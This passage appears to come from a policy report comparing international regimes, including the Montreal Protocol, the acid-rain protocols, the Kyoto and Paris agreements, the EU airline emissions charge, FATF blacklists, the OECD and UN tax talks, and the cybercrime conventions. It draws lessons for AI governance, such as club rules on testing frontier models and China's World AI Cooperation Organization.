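Clarity seems to have made the landmine ban easier to defend and harder to evade. Finland could not claim that the ban allowed new mines, so it had to leave publicly and explain why. By contrast, states can argue almost indefinitely about whether an intervention protects civilians. A clear AI rule, such as a ban on releasing a model before outside experts have tested it, would probably work more like the landmine ban. Governments might still abandon it in a crisis, but they would have to do so openly.

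Great-power participation did not guarantee a stronger norm. The great powers accepted the responsibility to protect on terms that left them free to decide each case, while the landmine ban achieved a good deal without them because clearing a minefield helps the people who live nearby, whatever Russia does. A rule on frontier models lacks that advantage if the United States or China stays out, and developers bound by the rule might come to feel about rivals outside it as Finland did about Russia.

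Control over how a norm is applied may be the most neglected of these features in AI. Suppose a few governments with the expertise to test frontier models claimed the right to declare a foreign model too dangerous and to cut its developer off from chips. Other states might accept the principle and still fear that those governments would favour their own companies. Brazil's paper suggests terms that could reassure them, such as published criteria and regular reports to a wider body. After Libya, they might also want each restriction to expire unless that body votes to renew it, so that those who imposed it can't keep it in place with a veto.

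## What do environmental treaties show about winning over outsiders?

The landmine ban did much good without the great powers, but pollution treaties can seldom do the same, because some pollutants do equal damage wherever a factory releases them, and production can move to countries that stay out. The states most eager to protect the environment have therefore had to win over reluctant ones, using trade restrictions, money, looser targets and, in one case, charges on foreign companies.

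### How the ozone treaty began

The Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the strongest example of a demanding rule that spread from a few states to all of them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, foam and aerosol sprays, could destroy the layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway soon restricted CFCs in sprays. These four countries and Finland formed the Toronto Group, which pressed for international controls.

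Talks on protecting the ozone layer began in 1981 under the UN Environment Programme. Any state could attend, but developing countries took little part at first. The United States wanted to start with aerosols, where it had already acted, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. In March 1985 negotiators settled for a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, which set no limits.

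Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that in October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, announced that substitutes for the most important ones could be on sale in volume within five years, given suitable incentives. Governments agreed on the protocol in September 1987. Members would halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and freeze those of three halons, which were used mainly to fight fires.

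Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the treaty at once, and eight of the 24 were developing countries. The treaty needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, but those states had to account for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it covered. Its drafters thus measured breadth by share of consumption as well as by number of governments.

### Trade restrictions, money and substitutes

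The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. Members had to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, and later also refrigerators and other products that contained them. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when they calculated their own consumption, so those exports counted against their allowances. A country could be exempted from these restrictions without joining if it kept to the treaty's limits. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* includes a 1992 decision that applied this exception to Colombia.

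The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals it controlled ten extra years to meet each target. China and India still refused to join. Together they had more than a third of the world's people, and demand for refrigerators was growing fast. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four obeyed the treaty. India objected that developed countries, with less than a quarter of the world's people, had consumed 88 percent of CFCs and should pay to solve the problem. It also feared having to buy substitutes that only foreign companies could make.

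In London in June 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs and strengthened their promise to share technology. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Pfluger concludes that money and technology were the main attraction for both governments, although India also wanted to avoid the trade restrictions. The timing supports this, since the restrictions were already in the 1987 text and neither government had joined in response. But the restrictions took effect in stages between 1990 and 1993, just as the money became available, so the dates can't fully separate the effects of the two. South Korea is a better test of the trade threat. It was a large exporter of cars and electronics, and it joined in 1992 without relying on the fund, so the threat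 to its exports is the most likely explanation.

Substitutes for CFCs made the threat easier to carry out and the payments smaller. American industries had insisted in the 1980s that no economical alternatives existed, but the OECD reports case studies in which many of them gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than predicted. Luck alone doesn't explain the substitutes, because DuPont's forecast depended on incentives and the prospect of a ban gave chemical companies a reason to invest. If the substitutes had stayed expensive, the fund would have needed far more money, and some of the founders might have left, as Barrett's theory of treaties without outside enforcement would predict.

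### A rule that became stricter as it spread

The ozone treaty became stricter as it gained members, unlike the growing club in the ten-state example, where reluctant newcomers loosened the rule. The treaty had 163 members by 1997 and included every UN member state by 2009. Its members tightened it four times in the first decade alone.

| Chemicals | First target for developed countries | Target by 1997 | Target for developing countries |
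|---|---|---|---|
| Five main CFCs | Halve by 1998 | End by 1996 | End by 2010 |
| Three halons | Freeze | End by 1994 | End by 2010 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Cut 85 percent by 1995 | End by 1996 | End by 2010 |
| Methyl bromide | End by 2010 | End by 2005 | End by 2015 |

Separate schedules are part of the explanation, because a country that needed more time could have it without slowing the others, as in Gilligan's model. It also helped that once the members agree to speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, the change binds all of them six months later, with no new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Companies that had invested in substitutes also stood to gain from an earlier ban.

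India's government had once suspected "green imperialism", but it later helped write the rules. In 2016 treaty members put forward four proposals to cover hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat lists India as the author of one of them.

Universal membership did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The reviews that followed identified a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions, according to the campaign group EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Scientists could detect the breach because they measure CFCs in the air, independently of what governments report. No equivalent instrument would reveal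 that a company had trained a dangerous AI model and skipped the tests.

Governments could apply other parts of the design to AI. They could close their markets to untested models from any country, member or not, and pay for testing centres where none exist. The substitutes are harder to copy, because a refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, whereas a developer that holds back a model for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

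### The 30 per cent club

The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution began with many members and weak commitments, and its more willing members later adopted stronger ones. Sweden and Norway had discovered that sulphur from other countries' power stations was acidifying their lakes. In 1979 more than thirty states from both sides of the Cold War signed the convention, agreeing to "endeavour to limit" air pollution but setting no numerical targets. In March 1984 ten of its members met in Ottawa and promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent. This "30 per cent club" had doubled in size by July 1985, when its members signed a binding protocol in Helsinki.

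The text (United Nations, 1987) requires each party to cut either its national emissions or its "transboundary fluxes", the pollution that crosses its borders, by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. The second option suited the Soviet Union, which could comply by cleaning up plants near its western border. Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, lists 21 signatories, counting Ukraine and Belarus separately from the Soviet Union, although they were part of it. Britain, a major source of Scandinavia's acid rain, is not on the list, and neither are Poland and the United States.

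Some of the countries that signed gave up very little. France had cut its sulphur emissions by roughly half between 1980 and 1985, largely because nuclear power was replacing oil and coal, so it had met the target before the protocol existed. In 2005 the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared countries that ratified with those that did not. Emissions fell substantially in the countries that ratified, but the researchers found no detectable effect of the protocol itself once they accounted for the kind of country that chose to ratify. Downs and colleagues described this problem of easy promises.

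A newer study, by contrast, found that the Helsinki protocol and two later ones, on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, led directly to sizeable reductions in emissions. According to a summary by the London School of Economics (LSE), the study estimated how emissions would have developed without the protocols. Neither study's method can directly measure what would have happened without them, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Still, the French case shows that a 30 percent target could mean a 30 percent cut in one country and no extra effort in another.

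The broad framework also let Britain stay in the convention while refusing the protocol. In 1994, Britain signed a successor that set different targets for different countries, based partly on how much acid the soil and water in each area could absorb. But countries still made easy promises. According to *New Gothenburg Protocol adopted*, when members revised a later protocol in 2012, the EU's members jointly promised to cut sulphur dioxide by 59 percent, yet most of them accepted obligations no stricter than what existing laws would already achieve.

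### Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

Climate negotiators had the ozone treaty as a model, but fossil fuels were far harder to replace than CFCs. Their three main agreements all came out of UN conferences open to every state. The agreements differed mostly in who had to cut emissions and who chose the targets.

| | Kyoto, 1997 | Copenhagen, 2009 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has targets | Industrialised countries | Countries that choose to pledge | Every member |
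| Who sets them | Negotiation | Each government | Each government |
| Legally binding to meet them | Yes | No | No |
| Main gain | Precise obligations | Pledges from both the United States and China | Near-universal membership |
| Main loss | The largest emitters had no binding limits | The conference did not adopt it | A government may promise very little |

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It set no targets for China and India, on the grounds that rich countries had caused most of the problem. The Montreal Protocol had made a similar distinction, but it set a date by which developing members' obligations began. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that harmed the American economy or set no limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified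 Kyoto. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. After its economic collapse, Russia could meet its target without any new policy. Kyoto had no trade restrictions like Montreal's, and no comparably cheap substitutes were available.

The leaders who wrote the Copenhagen Accord tried to fix this by letting each country choose its own pledge, but the way they negotiated it caused trouble. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) records that many delegations had already rejected a Danish plan to introduce new texts, insisting on the drafts that all parties had worked on. A group of 26 leaders then agreed on the accord on the final day. President Obama announced the deal to reporters before many delegates had seen it, and Third World Network writes that even some of the 26 had not seen the final draft.

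Adopting the Copenhagen Accord required consensus, and Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela blocked it, The Diplomat's *Taking the Hope out of Hopenhagen* (2009) reported. The conference only "took note" of the accord. South Centre's *Copenhagen and After* (2013), written from a developing-country perspective, puts objections to the procedure first and objections to the content second. Tuvalu objected to both. Its negotiator condemned "negotiation by media", according to Inside Climate News' *Obama's Copenhagen Pact Unravels* (2009), and the country wanted a limit of 1.5 degrees Celsius, which the accord did not set.

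Including a few more countries in the talks might not have helped. Grenada, which then chaired the alliance of small island states, was one of the 26, but Tuvalu still objected. Third World Resurgence reports that Saudi Arabia, also one of the 26, opposed giving the accord any formal standing because there had been no consensus. Helping to negotiate a text does not commit a government to it, particularly if the government never wanted a strong agreement.

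The next UN conference adopted most of the accord's substance in 2010, over Bolivia's objection, and national pledges became the basis of the Paris Agreement. By then governments had spent years preparing for this method, and nearly all of them submitted a pledge. The agreement also included the goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, which was part of what Tuvalu had argued for six years earlier.

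The Paris Agreement requires governments to submit a pledge, report on their progress and renew the pledge every five years, but not to achieve what they promised. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if every government met its pledge. The agreement has lasted through two American withdrawals, the second of which took effect in January 2026. This is some evidence that it is durable, although the other members have little reason to leave because they set their own targets.

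### Charging foreign airlines

In aviation, a group of rich states tried to apply a strict rule to everyone at once. The Kyoto Protocol had left emissions from international flights to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. In 2008, after ten years of little progress at ICAO, the EU decided to include all flights to and from its airports in its emissions trading system, starting in 2012. Airlines of every nationality would need an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted during the whole flight, not just the part over Europe.

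Vihma and van Asselt (2014), in *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions*, put the extra cost of the EU's aviation emissions scheme at only one or two euros per passenger on an overseas flight. The EU gave away most of the allowances at first, exempted countries with very little air traffic, and offered to withdraw the scheme if ICAO agreed on a global one. The EU's highest court ruled that the law was compatible with international law.

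Other governments still objected. In February 2012, 23 countries meeting in Moscow demanded that the EU stop applying the law to foreign airlines (IISD, 2012). They included the United States, China, India and Russia, which seldom agree on climate policy. China and India told their airlines not to comply without permission, the US Congress prepared a law that could forbid American airlines to take part, and China suspended an order for 55 Airbus planes. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders will not retaliate against his climate club, but here they retaliated over a charge of a couple of euros.

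France, Germany and Britain began to worry about losing aircraft sales and transatlantic traffic. On 12 November 2012, a day before Congress passed its bill, the European Commission proposed suspending the charge on flights to and from other continents. Vihma and van Asselt report that the law's coverage fell from 210 million tons of carbon dioxide to 84 million. Two weeks later, a Chinese airline ordered 60 Airbus planes.

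The EU's opponents were defending more than their airlines' profits. At ICAO's assembly in 2013, members voted 97 to 39 that no state should include another's airlines in such a scheme without its agreement. Many of the 97 were small developing countries that the EU had exempted. Some may have feared that the exemption would not last, or wanted to please a larger ally, but their votes are still strong evidence of a legitimacy backlash, because a government that votes against a charge it doesn't have to pay probably objects to who imposed it.

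### Did the airline charge fail?

The same 2013 assembly agreed to develop a global scheme, and in 2016 ICAO adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). The order of events suggests that the EU's threat helped. By ICAO's own account, its work on such measures dates back to about 1995, and its assembly backed an open emissions trading system in 2001, but no scheme resulted. Even Owens Thomsen (2026), who opposes the EU's current plans, writes in *Europe and the ETS* for the airlines' association IATA that Europe "can take credit for its role" in the 2016 agreement. The 2015 Paris Agreement may also have contributed, but airlines wanted a single global scheme mainly to avoid a patchwork of regional ones, which the EU had made a real prospect.

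The global scheme is much weaker than the one it replaced. Under the EU system, a falling cap limits total emissions. Under CORSIA, airlines buy credits from climate projects elsewhere, and only for emissions above a baseline. In 2022 ICAO set that baseline at 85 percent of the 2019 level. Carbon Market Watch's *Time for EU to act on airline emissions* (2022) cites an estimate that this change reduced the share of emissions covered in 2030 from 31.7 to 22 percent. CORSIA credits are also cheaper, at $10 to $22 a ton compared with €66 to €93 for EU allowances, according to *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026).

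CORSIA has nevertheless spread. It started with 88 states in 2021 and will have 134 from 2027, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026). Participation is voluntary until 2027, when the rules begin to require states with a large share of air traffic to take part. GreenAir News reported that China, India and Brazil had still not joined as of July 2026.

So the EU forced a universal agreement, but could not make it as strict as its own rule. The agreement also made it harder for the EU to go further alone. In July 2026 the Commission judged CORSIA too weak and proposed charging, from 2029, for flights from Europe to destinations up to 5,000 kilometres away. That would cover flights to Dubai and Istanbul but not to the United States or China, where Brazzola thinks a charge would have done the most geopolitical harm. A campaigner quoted by GreenAir News said the boundary showed "who holds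 the power over EU aviation policy".

ICAO replied that the plan would undermine the only global measure. Lampert (2026) reported in *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency* that Saudi Arabia asked ICAO's members in November 2026 to support CORSIA as the sole scheme for international flights. Brazzola notes that airlines that had considered CORSIA inadequate now want to strengthen it, evidently to keep the EU's system off their international routes. The threat of a stricter regional rule may therefore still improve the global one.

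A weak universal rule on testing AI models could become the same kind of obstacle, because governments and companies could cite it against any group that wanted to demand more. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem with a single sentence that lets members take stricter measures than the treaty requires.

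## When do excluded states reject a club's rules or build a rival forum?

Many of the governments that voted against the EU's airline charge in 2013 were probably denying that the EU had legitimacy, a right to rule that others accept. Governments outside a club often make this complaint and then follow the club's rules anyway. But sometimes they take the subject to a body they prefer, usually the United Nations, or found a new one. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested Multilateralism*, call these two responses "regime shifting" and "competitive regime creation". The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other countries founded in July 2026, may be the latest example of the second.

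### Three complaints about a club

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules and penalize violations, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. Resistance depends on whether people believe an institution has the right to rule, but those who resist usually argue that it actually lacks that right.

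Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid committing serious injustices, bring benefits that the feasible alternatives would not, and live up to its own stated goals and procedures. Outsiders also need enough information to check whether it meets these conditions. Buchanan and Keohane don't think the consent of states is enough, because a weak state may have no acceptable alternative to agreeing.

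These tests help to sort the complaints that outsiders make about clubs:

- **Who decides.** The club makes rules for states that have no vote. This is a complaint about consent and accountability, and the remedy is a seat.
- **How members apply the rules.** The club punishes outsiders for what its own members do. It is failing to live up to its stated principles, and a seat for the outsiders may not cure that.
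- **Who pays.** The rule costs outsiders more than it brings them. Money, extra time or lighter obligations may settle this.

The third complaint fits the theory only loosely. Buchanan and Keohane don't require a legitimate institution to be perfectly fair in sharing its benefits, because states disagree about what fairness is.

Governments may also complain about procedure to hide that they dislike the rule itself. A sincere objector usually proposes a specific remedy, softens once it gets one, and makes the same complaint about procedures that favour it. A strategic objector tends to find a new complaint once the old one is resolved, and to run its own institutions in the way it condemns. China, for example, criticises exclusive clubs but has opposed India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. None of these signs is conclusive, and a government with strategic motives can recruit others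 whose objections are sincere.

### Money laundering: blacklists without a rival

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from moving their profits through banks. A year later it published 40 recommendations, including that banks should identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The FATF has only about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies whose members assess one another.

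Threats helped the FATF's rules spread. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF examined 47 countries and territories outside its membership and blacklisted 23 of them, including Nauru, Dominica, Israel and Russia. These places had no vote on the list, and members told their banks to take extra care with customers from them. All 23 eventually changed their laws or practices enough to get off the list, with Myanmar the last to do so in 2006.

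Sharman (2008), in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion*, asked why developing countries adopted anti-money-laundering laws despite little evidence that they worked. Some countries feared the blacklist. Some wanted to reassure foreign banks and investors who might otherwise prefer a competitor, and others copied the rules because a modern state was supposed to have them. Of the four mechanisms that Simmons and colleagues describe, Sharman's account includes coercion, competition and emulation, but hardly any learning.

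The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can't impose fines, but Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors enforce its rules by treating listed countries as a greater risk. Morse found that countries on the lists published since 2010 were more likely than others to criminalize terrorist financing in line with FATF standards. Kida and Paetzold (2021), at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that being placed on the "grey list", the milder of the two current lists, cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Some of those countries might have been losing investors already, but a finance minister who sees that estimate is unlikely to wait for better evidence before trying to keep their country off the list.

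Outsiders have made all three complaints about the FATF. Small states objected that they had no say in the blacklist. Poor countries had to pay for regulators and paperwork, and some lost their links to foreign banks that no longer thought the business worth the risk. Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, called the process political. In 2021 India's foreign minister reportedly told party colleagues that India had helped to keep Pakistan on the list. Pakistan still completed the 34 tasks the FATF set it.

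Good evidence supports the charge of double standards. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world to ask for untraceable companies. Firms in places known as tax havens followed the rules on identifying customers much more often than firms in the United States and other rich countries did.

Yet nobody has built a rival to the FATF. A new organisation could have declared a blacklisted country clean, but banks in New York and London would have kept using the FATF's list. The FATF also admitted the states best able to lead opposition to it. Russia joined in 2003, three years after it appeared on the first blacklist, followed by China in 2007 and India in 2010. The FATF suspended Russia in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia still belongs to the Eurasian regional body. Smaller states belonged to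 regional bodies of their own. The grey list has since included full members such as Turkey and South Africa, which weakens the complaint that only outsiders suffer.

### Tax: a seat that came too late

The OECD tried to blacklist tax havens and had to retreat. In 2000 it named 35 of them and threatened them with "defensive measures". The havens pointed out that two OECD members, Switzerland and Luxembourg, had refused to accept the same standards, and demanded a "level playing field". In *Havens in a Storm* (2006), Sharman argues that this objection worked because the OECD depended on a reputation for impartial expertise. The United States also withdrew much of its support for the campaign in 2001, so the havens may have won partly because George W. Bush was elected.

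The OECD then tried to include more countries. Since 2016 non-members have been able to negotiate on a formally equal footing in its Inclusive Framework, which now has more than 140 members. To join, however, a country had to accept minimum standards that the OECD and the G20 had finished writing in 2015. In October 2021 Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused a two-part deal that all the other members accepted.

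The first part, which has never taken effect, would let countries tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals wherever their customers live. For a company with €30 billion in sales and €6 billion in profit, the profit above 10 percent of sales is €3 billion, and a quarter of that, €750 million, would be shared among those countries. A country with 0.1 percent of the company's sales could tax about €750,000, raising €225,000 at a 30 percent rate. In return, it would have to give up any digital services tax of its own, such as the one Kenya already had.

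The second part sets a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals. If a country taxes a multinational's profits below that rate, other countries may collect the difference, even if the low-tax country never agreed to the deal.

African governments led a campaign to move international tax negotiations to the UN. In November 2023 a committee of the General Assembly voted 125 to 48 to begin work on a UN tax convention, with most OECD members against. Negotiations on the text started in 2025 and should finish in 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. In January 2026, the OECD's Inclusive Framework agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the minimum tax, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum tax. The exemption came too late to have caused the UN negotiations, but it gave the OECD's critics a new example of a rule being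 relaxed for the most powerful member.

Developing countries' objection to who decides tax rules seems mostly sincere. They asked for an intergovernmental tax body at the UN in 2015, six years before the two-part deal, and kept asking after the OECD offered them seats. But they also expect UN rules to bring them more revenue. Most have stayed in the OECD's Inclusive Framework, so they are bargaining in both forums.

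### Cybercrime: a rival text that copied the original

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 was the first treaty on computer crime. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa helped draft it, although they were not members of the Council. Other non-member states could join only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite them. Russia, a member of the Council at the time, refused to sign. It objected to a clause that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, as long as someone with lawful authority over the data agrees.

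In December 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal to negotiate a UN treaty, by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Russia wanted a much longer list of crimes, including some connected with extremism, but didn't get most of them. Near the end of the talks Iran forced a vote on removing a clause that protects human rights, and lost by 102 to 23. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

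| | Budapest Convention | Hanoi Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Council of Europe members and four other states | A committee open to all UN members |
| Who can join | Its drafters, and others by invitation | Any state |
| Crimes | Hacking, computer fraud, child sexual abuse images, copyright violations | Mostly the same without copyright, plus grooming children and sharing intimate images without consent |
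| Sharing electronic evidence | For any crime | For crimes in the convention and others with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Reaching data stored abroad | Sometimes allowed without the other government's permission | No equivalent clause |
| Help for poorer states | Training programmes outside the treaty | A chapter on technical assistance |
| Support | 81 parties in late 2025 | 72 signatures at the opening; takes effect after 40 ratifications |

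Russia's objection looks strategic, since it proposed a different treaty with wider police powers when it could have asked to amend one clause. India and Brazil objected more simply to being asked to join a treaty they had not helped write. Brazil joined anyway in 2022, during the UN talks, as did Nigeria. The Budapest Convention gained about 17 parties between the 2019 vote and late 2025, so the rival negotiations did not stop its growth and may have made its members keener to recruit.

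The Hanoi text also brought the older convention's definitions of crimes to more countries. Australia, Britain and France signed it, but the United States did not. Human rights groups still consider it dangerous because a government that gives long sentences for dissent can ask other countries for evidence about dissidents. The Hanoi text allows a state to refuse such a request but doesn't require it to.

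### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Ten of the 29 founders were African, and the others included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) notes that no major Western democracy signed. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India also stayed out.

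Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the agreement at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that there were 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

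*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its practical priorities are mostly about development. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) lists training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. It adds that membership will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. If so, WAICO requires very little of its members so far.

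According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. Any state may join, and the council can admit non-members as observers, which makes WAICO easier to enter than the Budapest Convention or the G7. But China chose the subject, the host city and the timing, and a state that joins next year will have had no more say in the founding text than Brazil had in the text of the Budapest Convention.

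### What it offers states outside the G7

China's invitation to join the new organisation came at a good time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Days later, leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, according to TNW's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). On the day the summit ended, China's foreign minister invited every country to join. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were publishing capable models that anyone could download.

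A government that had just watched foreign customers lose a service overnight could want a second supplier without sharing Beijing's politics. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Xi is betting on countries that can't afford the best American models and are wary of following rules from institutions they didn't build. She calls the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, which have had little success.

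WAICO also promises help with building capacity, which governments say they want. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the UN's dialogue on AI in July, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A club that offers a poor country a testing rule but no help with building capacity is addressing a lower priority for that country's government.

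WAICO members have not necessarily chosen a side. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply of chips and minerals. Brazil and Kenya, both WAICO founders, took part in the G7 summit as partner countries. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes Cameroon, another founder, testing a model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe. It also quotes a Tanzanian official planning a national model that local firms could build on either Chinese or American technology. Tanzania joined WAICO three days after the article appeared.

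This fits the Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026), which analysed 327 policy documents from the African Union, ASEAN, APEC and the G20 and concluded that most of the world rejects a choice between Washington and Beijing. However, the documents end in 2024, and APEC and the G20 both include the United States and China, so they are weak evidence of whether other states reject that choice. The actions of WAICO's members in the summer of 2026 are better evidence.

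### How far does it reach?

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members have nearly half of the world's territory and population. By recent figures, the members' populations add up to about 40 percent of the world's, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. No member except China has developers comparable to the leading American ones.

Experts at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO's launch more of an "optics exercise" than a set of commitments. They also remarked on how few African countries took part, but ten of the 29 signatures were African. Their doubts about commitments are better supported. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Veronika Blablová says that WAICO mostly brings together projects China was already running with individual countries,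 and that little is known about its funding.

Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Divided equally among WAICO's 37 members other than China, that comes to 27 places a year each, and fewer if non-members share them. Training 27 officials a year would be a real gain for a small ministry but would make little difference to Indonesia.

### Exclusion or influence?

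China can fairly say that others have shut it out. It has no seat in the G7 or the OECD, and the G7 held its June discussions without it. But Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese officials and companies complained most about export controls and lists of restricted firms, which the United States imposes by itself. No G7 or OECD text on AI safety restricts anyone's access to chips. WAICO is therefore a poor example of a backlash against a club's safety norms, since those norms have required almost nothing of China.

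The dates are also evidence against exclusion as the only cause of WAICO. China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and SESEC traces WAICO's principles to that initiative. Li proposed the organisation eleven months before the American order to Anthropic, so the order can't explain why China proposed it, though it may help to explain why other governments signed.

Some critics see a plan to change the rules. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that China wants to normalize state control of information, and that members could then promote this approach in more powerful bodies. The US State Department told Capelouto that Chinese partnerships end in "dependency on Chinese infrastructure". Blablová expects norms to spread more through the Chinese models and equipment that WAICO's members adopt than through its documents. If so,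 the share of ministries and companies running Chinese models would be a better measure of WAICO's influence than its number of members.

Graylin and colleagues judge that China intends WAICO to compete with the UN, but that its substance complements the UN's work, because training and access to computing are also what the UN proposes to fund. That seems about right for 2026. One sign to watch is whether China stays open when doing so hurts its own interests. By July Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. A state that sincerely objected to the American restrictions would find those limits awkward to defend.

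### Testing the triggers

The complaints in these cases suggest that a club provokes a backlash when it applies its rules to non-members, penalises states that have no vote, imposes costs without helping to meet them, or excuses its own members.

| | FATF | OECD tax rules | Budapest Convention | AI before WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to non-members | Yes | Yes | No | Not by the clubs |
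| Penalties without a vote | Yes | Threatened in 2000 | No | American export controls |
| Costs without enough assistance | Often | Yes | Slight | Few costs so far |
| Double standards | Yes | Yes | Not a main complaint | Access for "trusted partners" |
| Rival forum | None | UN negotiations | UN convention | WAICO |

The list of triggers predicts rival forums poorly. Every trigger was present for the FATF, which has no rival, while hardly any were present for the Budapest Convention, which does have one. The triggers seem to predict resentment better than they predict what governments do about it. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, particularly as three of them are well known because a rival appeared.

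Two other conditions distinguish these cases more clearly. A rival forum needs a sponsor willing to bear the burden and able to recruit others, such as Russia on cybercrime, the African states on tax, or China on AI. It also needs to offer something that outsiders can use without the club's permission. A UN convention can create new tax rights or channels for sharing evidence, and a Chinese model can run on a Kenyan server without the G7's approval, but a UN vote can't make a bank lend to a blacklisted country. Similarly, buyers of nuclear technology resented the suppliers' group for decades but couldn't form a rival one because they had little to supply.

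Assistance can also keep excluded states from rejecting a club's rules when they otherwise might. The Montreal Protocol penalised non-members, yet China and India joined once there was funding for their costs. Its drafters had also negotiated in a forum open to every state, so it is hard to know how much the funding mattered.

In AI, excluded states already have a sponsor and a usable alternative. Suppose the G7 closed its markets to any model that its testers had not approved. That would apply a club's rule to non-members and penalise them without giving them a vote, as the FATF did to Nauru. Nauru had nowhere else to bank, but a developer in Shanghai could sell to WAICO's members instead. Those members would have a good reason to buy from it if the G7's testers had approved a risky American model.

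## How far have AI principles written by small groups of states travelled?

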